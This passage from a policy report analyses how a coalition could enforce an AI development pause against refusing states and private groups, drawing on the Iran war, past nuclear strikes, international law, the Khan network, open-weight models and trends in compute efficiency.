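The war has harmed all sides, as well as countries outside it. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* describes oil shocks around the world. Iran also fired at targets in Gulf states. Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) found that the fighting was draining American military stocks. In May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates,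 forcing it to use backup generators, according to the IAEA (2026).

In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision and the United States would lift its sanctions. But the ceasefire broke down two weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). American intelligence analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

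In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Both have a veto on the Security Council, so new sanctions were unlikely, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*. By November the US and Iran were negotiating again. Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.

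Iran has probably lost years of work on its enrichment plants. But gaining that delay involved the attackers in a long war, and they can no longer measure how much of the delay is left. A coalition that bombed a refuser's data centres could be just as unsure how many chips had survived.

### The wider record

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have done the most systematic research on attacks against nuclear facilities. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941. Several took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on Bushehr in the 1980s.

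*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, found that peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes rarely succeeded in delaying the bomb, and warned that a strike could be counterproductive if it made the target more determined. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on Osirak, adds that a strike can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. There are so few cases that judging one or two differently would noticeably change the success rate.

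As with sanctions, looking only at the attacks that took place may understate what force achieves, because the threat of force may deter states that are never attacked. Matthew Kroenig, quoted in The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, argues that after the strikes on Iran, other leaders must expect a nuclear weapons programme to end in a confrontation with the Pentagon. That expectation may deter some leaders but lead others to hide their programmes better or finish them sooner, and it is too early to tell which reaction will be more common.

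### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many lawyers also accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but a rival's training run would rarely meet that test. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

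Members of a pause treaty could not make attacks on outsiders lawful by agreeing to it among themselves. A state outside the treaty keeps all its rights under the UN Charter, because it never agreed to give any up. Article 103 also puts a state's Charter duties above its duties under any other treaty, and most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as one of the few rules that no treaty can override. A member could perhaps consent in advance to certain actions on its own territory, though lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still hold if the member later objected.

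The article on protective actions in MIRI's draft agreement could not make it legal to bomb a non-party's data centre. A cyber operation that caused serious physical damage would raise the same legal problem, because many governments treat such operations as a use of force.

The coalition could instead ask the Security Council to authorise force. This might succeed if both the United States and China belonged to the coalition. In 1990 the Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, with China abstaining. But the Council would never authorise an attack on one of the five states that hold a veto, and it probably wouldn't authorise one on a close ally of those states.

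States have attacked nuclear sites without authorisation and suffered few legal consequences. The greater danger for a coalition is political, because governments that thought an attack illegal might stop enforcing the chip controls and sanctions that the pause relied on.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using force in AI competition comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) and does not involve a pause treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

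The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying to break away. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could work without trust or a signed agreement. Under MAIM, a refuser would be any state that tried aggressively to get ahead, whether or not it had promised not to.

Critics object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI projects advance gradually, and a rival may not see how far they have got. One possible red line is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems rapidly developing their own successors. But developers hand over research to AI little by little, so governments could easily disagree about whether a project had crossed that line.

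Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining thresholds is hard and has no purely technical solution. They recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate and make their data centres more transparent to one another. These measures are sensible, but they would require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

A state could also protect its project by spreading it over many sites or putting it underground. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (September 2026), for example, described alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, an Iranian nuclear site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. But a large underground data centre would take years to build and need a lot of power and cooling. Rivals would probably notice the construction and might attack before it was finished.

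An attack would also come too late if the refuser had already trained a dangerous model, since it could have copied the model elsewhere. The refuser would still need chips to run the copies on a large scale or train a successor.

Under Gan's square-root rule, destroying most of those chips would slow the refuser's research as a whole less than it would slow a single training run. If an attack destroyed four-fifths of them, a training run that would have taken three months would take 15. Research as a whole would continue at about 45 per cent of its old speed, so progress that would have taken six months would take a little over 13.

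That delay could last much longer if the refuser couldn't replace its chips. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but most countries could not make an advanced AI chip. Force would therefore work best when combined with supplier controls, especially against a state with a few large sites and no chip industry. China, by contrast, could start replacing lost chips with ones from Huawei's factories.

### Refusers with nuclear weapons

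Force has never stopped the nuclear programme of a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969, during border fighting with China, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at the Dimona reactor in Israel, which had nuclear weapons. The missiles did not damage the reactor, and Israel did not strike back.

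In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, who would accept substantial harm if they thought the nuclear program was a serious enough threat. This helps explain the war with Iran. But nearly all the attacks were on states without nuclear weapons, so the finding is weak evidence of how governments would weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation.

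US sabotage of North Korea's missile programme may be the closest anyone has come to success against a nuclear-armed state. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic sabotage in 2014, when North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons. Many missiles failed, though nobody outside the two governments could tell how many of the failures it caused. North Korea did not go to war over the sabotage, but it still flew its first intercontinental missile in July 2017.

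Nuclear-armed states do not always respond to attacks with nuclear weapons. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and the raid left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting the danger of escalation by starting with covert sabotage before any stronger measures, and by building data centres far from cities. This might work when only a single training run is disrupted. It would be less reassuring if one country were about to destroy most of another's data centres, because the target might take this for the first stage of a larger war. The target could also retaliate against the attacker's data centres, and by then much of the economy might depend on them.

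MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts more of this risk. In a 2023 article for Time, he called for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. His position follows if superintelligence would kill everyone, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But a government that did not share his belief about superintelligence would see the strike only as an attack on its territory, and its response would determine whether the war went nuclear.

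If the United States or China refused to join a pause, the coalition could use covert sabotage at some risk, but it could not safely plan on destroying that country's AI programme. Even a much weaker country that refused might be hard to attack if a nuclear-armed ally protected it, or if American or Chinese companies owned the data centres on its territory.

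## Companies, researchers and private networks that refuse

Sanctions and air strikes put pressure on governments, but a private refuser may have no trade to cut off and no fixed site to bomb. Large companies are the easiest to deal with because they need big data centres, which are hard to hide above about 10,000 chips, and the host country's government can order them to stop. Small groups, and researchers who are willing to move, are harder to control. Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network is the best-known example of how long such people can keep operating.

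### The Khan network

Khan built the network in the 1970s to buy centrifuge parts for Pakistan's own bomb programme, and later used it to sell them. In 1987, Iranian officials in Dubai paid about $3 million for centrifuge designs, according to openDemocracy. They struggled to build centrifuges from them, so they came back in 1993 for machines and parts.

Albright and Hinderstein describe the Khan network's other customers in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. In late 1990 Khan offered to help Iraq, but Iraqi officials suspected an American trap and asked for a sample first. North Korea received designs and a few centrifuges. Libya placed the biggest order, for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, which could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge had about a hundred different components, so the network had to make or buy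 roughly a million parts. The network also gave Libya a bomb design that Pakistan had apparently obtained from China.

The network split the work so that few suppliers could tell what they were helping to build. A Malaysian factory made 15 per cent of the components for Libya, and its owners seem not to have known what the parts were for. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment that feeds uranium gas in and out of the centrifuges. Suppliers sent the goods to Dubai under false papers, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* notes that the network sought out countries with weak export laws. But the network also recruited suppliers in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

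American intelligence had got inside the network by 2000, but the sales continued. On 4 October 2003 a German ship called the *BBC China* made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where American and Italian authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) explains that the seizure gave the United States and Britain physical proof, so they could confront Libya without exposing all their informants. After Libya agreed to disarm, it helped investigators find more of the suppliers. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, nearly 17 years after the Dubai deal.

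Few people faced serious punishment. Khan confessed and received a conditional pardon, and a year later Pakistan had not prosecuted anyone. Swiss authorities eventually dropped part of their case against a family of engineers accused of organising the Malaysian shipments, according to American RadioWorks.

### How well the two responses work

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw private trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control exports of related materials. Because the resolution is binding, it applies even to states that never joined the treaties on those weapons.

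By 2025, 185 states had reported on what they were doing to implement the resolution and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), the Security Council body that oversees it. A report doesn't prove that a country's customs officers check anything, and the committee has little capacity to find out. It got a new chair only in late May 2025, and after that it was still trying to agree on a programme of work that would run until the following January. In March 2026 it was again waiting for a chair. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as a key milestone the committee's first voluntary guide to export controls, which came more than 21 years after the resolution was adopted.

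The second response, the Proliferation Security Initiative, is a voluntary arrangement for stopping shipments. It grew partly out of an incident in December 2002, when a Spanish warship found 15 Scud-type missiles on a North Korean ship bound for Yemen and had to let them go because nobody had the legal authority to seize them. President George W. Bush announced the initiative five months later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), members review their own laws, practise searches together and agree in advance to let others board their merchant ships. The initiative has no secretariat and no power over government ships or aircraft.

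The initiative has grown from 11 member states to 116, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*, issued after an exercise in Tokyo in December 2025. China, Pakistan and South Africa had still not joined in 2018. Nobody can say how much the initiative has achieved. CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative* reports that by 2009 it had been credited with at least fifty seizures, but the details are secret and some might have happened anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts the *BBC China* interception among the initiative's successes, while others say it was part of a separate operation.

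An AI coalition would still benefit from a resolution like 1540, which would oblige states outside the pause to control their own companies. It could pass only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. Ship searches could catch smuggled chips, but not a model sent over the internet.

### Models that nobody can recall

Khan's customers needed a great deal of help to use what they bought. RUSI notes that the network had trouble passing on expertise, and that some of its goods were so poor that Khan had to replace them. A copied AI model, by contrast, works exactly as well as the original. In *The Closing Window*, a study for MIRI of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but someone with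 a copy can run it on a few.

Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, governments cannot get them back through a later agreement. Even if the developer shares them with only a few people, inspectors cannot reliably confirm that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and argues that governments must act before anyone trains one.

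Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only about four months on Epoch AI's index. If a treaty stopped larger training runs but let developers keep publishing model weights, models as capable as the best ones at the start of the pause could become public within months. Private groups could then modify those models, which takes far less compute than training their own. The coalition would have to ban such releases from the day the pause began. It would also need China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

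### How fast the compute requirement falls

A private group also benefits because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, though researchers disagree widely about how fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale and estimates how much less training compute newer models needed to reach the same score. Its central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models it uses to measure the effect of extra compute.

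The newest figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), works out at about 2.5 times a year. It combines three estimates based on training with one of the compute needed to run a model, so it is less suited to a limit on training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, which includes improvements in data and in the later stages of training.

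Other estimates are more extreme. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithms alone improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.6 a year, with data and model size held fixed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and gets its figure of 60 by weighting those levels subjectively.

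Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP today, and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24. The requirement has to fall tenfold before a developer can reach that capability within the limit. If it falls by a factor of r each year, that takes

years = ln(10) / ln(r)

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
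| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 60 times | 7 months |

On Ho and colleagues' estimate, developers could achieve the capability without exceeding the limit from about March 2028. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit to keep restricting the same capabilities.

A pause would probably slow all these rates, and a small group might benefit less than the large laboratories did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more at larger scale. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that switching to it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small experiment, and by a factor of 26 in an experiment thirty times larger.

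### Training spread over many small sites

A group that can't assemble one large cluster might try to train a model across many small ones. This is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results, and the internet is far slower than the connections inside a data centre. The sites therefore have to work separately for longer between exchanges. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are both still publishing ways to make this kind of training more efficient.

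One of the largest public examples is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 5 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). That is about half the MIRI draft's limit, but a two-hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26.

This makes distributed training a much bigger problem for a strict treaty than for a loose one. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s uninspected. One cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but two dozen could do it in a month if they lost nothing to slow connections. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three months would take about 800 of them, and a conspiracy that size would probably leak. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of uninspected clusters or lowering the size limit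 further, but a lower size limit would mean inspecting many more harmless owners.

### Limits on research and on researchers

MIRI would also try to stop AI algorithms from improving. Its draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. It also forbids people and companies, as well as governments, from assisting such research.

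Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The coalition would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make it more expensive for a refuser to hire them. Scher and colleagues think these measures are manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

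The obvious objection to restricting research is that governments would decide which ideas people may study. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but see no alternative. They argue that if the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and monitoring those would be worse than restricting research. They also worry that another innovation like the transformer, which was equal to about two years of normal progress, could arrive with little warning.

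They respond to the charge that their plan would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would be a greater threat to freedom. They suggest limiting the new powers to a narrow purpose and having several countries control them. They also note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But such restrictions can fail. In 1979 the US government got a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

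Enforcement would be difficult too. Barnett acknowledges that interviews are of little use if researchers move to a country that won't cooperate, though a government would struggle to recruit many well-known researchers unnoticed. It is also unclear what the ban should cover. Epoch AI thinks that much of the fall in compute needs may come from better training data, which a ban on algorithms alone would miss, but extending the ban to data would restrict a lot of ordinary software work.

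Even an imperfect ban on research would slow AI development, because researchers get less done when they can't publish, raise money or use large clusters. But it would punish people for work that many of them consider harmless, and a government could easily use the same powers against its critics. The coalition could reasonably do without a ban for a pause of a year or so, but Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary for anything longer than a few months.

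### Short pauses and long ones

Private groups that refuse to join are a small problem for a short pause. To train a model with 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months, a group would need about 3,000 H100s, which would have cost about $94 million in 2025. Few private groups could buy that many without a supplier noticing. The model would also be well behind the frontier, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

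The problem looks much worse in a long pause. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the same group would need 500 chips after one year, 83 after two and 14 after three. Fourteen chips would cost less than $450,000 and fall below the MIRI draft's limit for inspection. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fall below that limit after about four years. At Tadepalli's slower rate, the first model would take nearly six years to fall below it and the second just over eight.

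If the coalition had stopped at a safe level of capability, a group that refused to join could reach that level without this being a disaster in itself, because it would have to go further to build a dangerous system. The danger would come much sooner if, before the pause began, someone had released a model that could do AI research. A small group could then use copies of the model to improve algorithms, and limits on human researchers would achieve little. A coalition that wanted a long pause would gain the most time by stopping before such a model exists.
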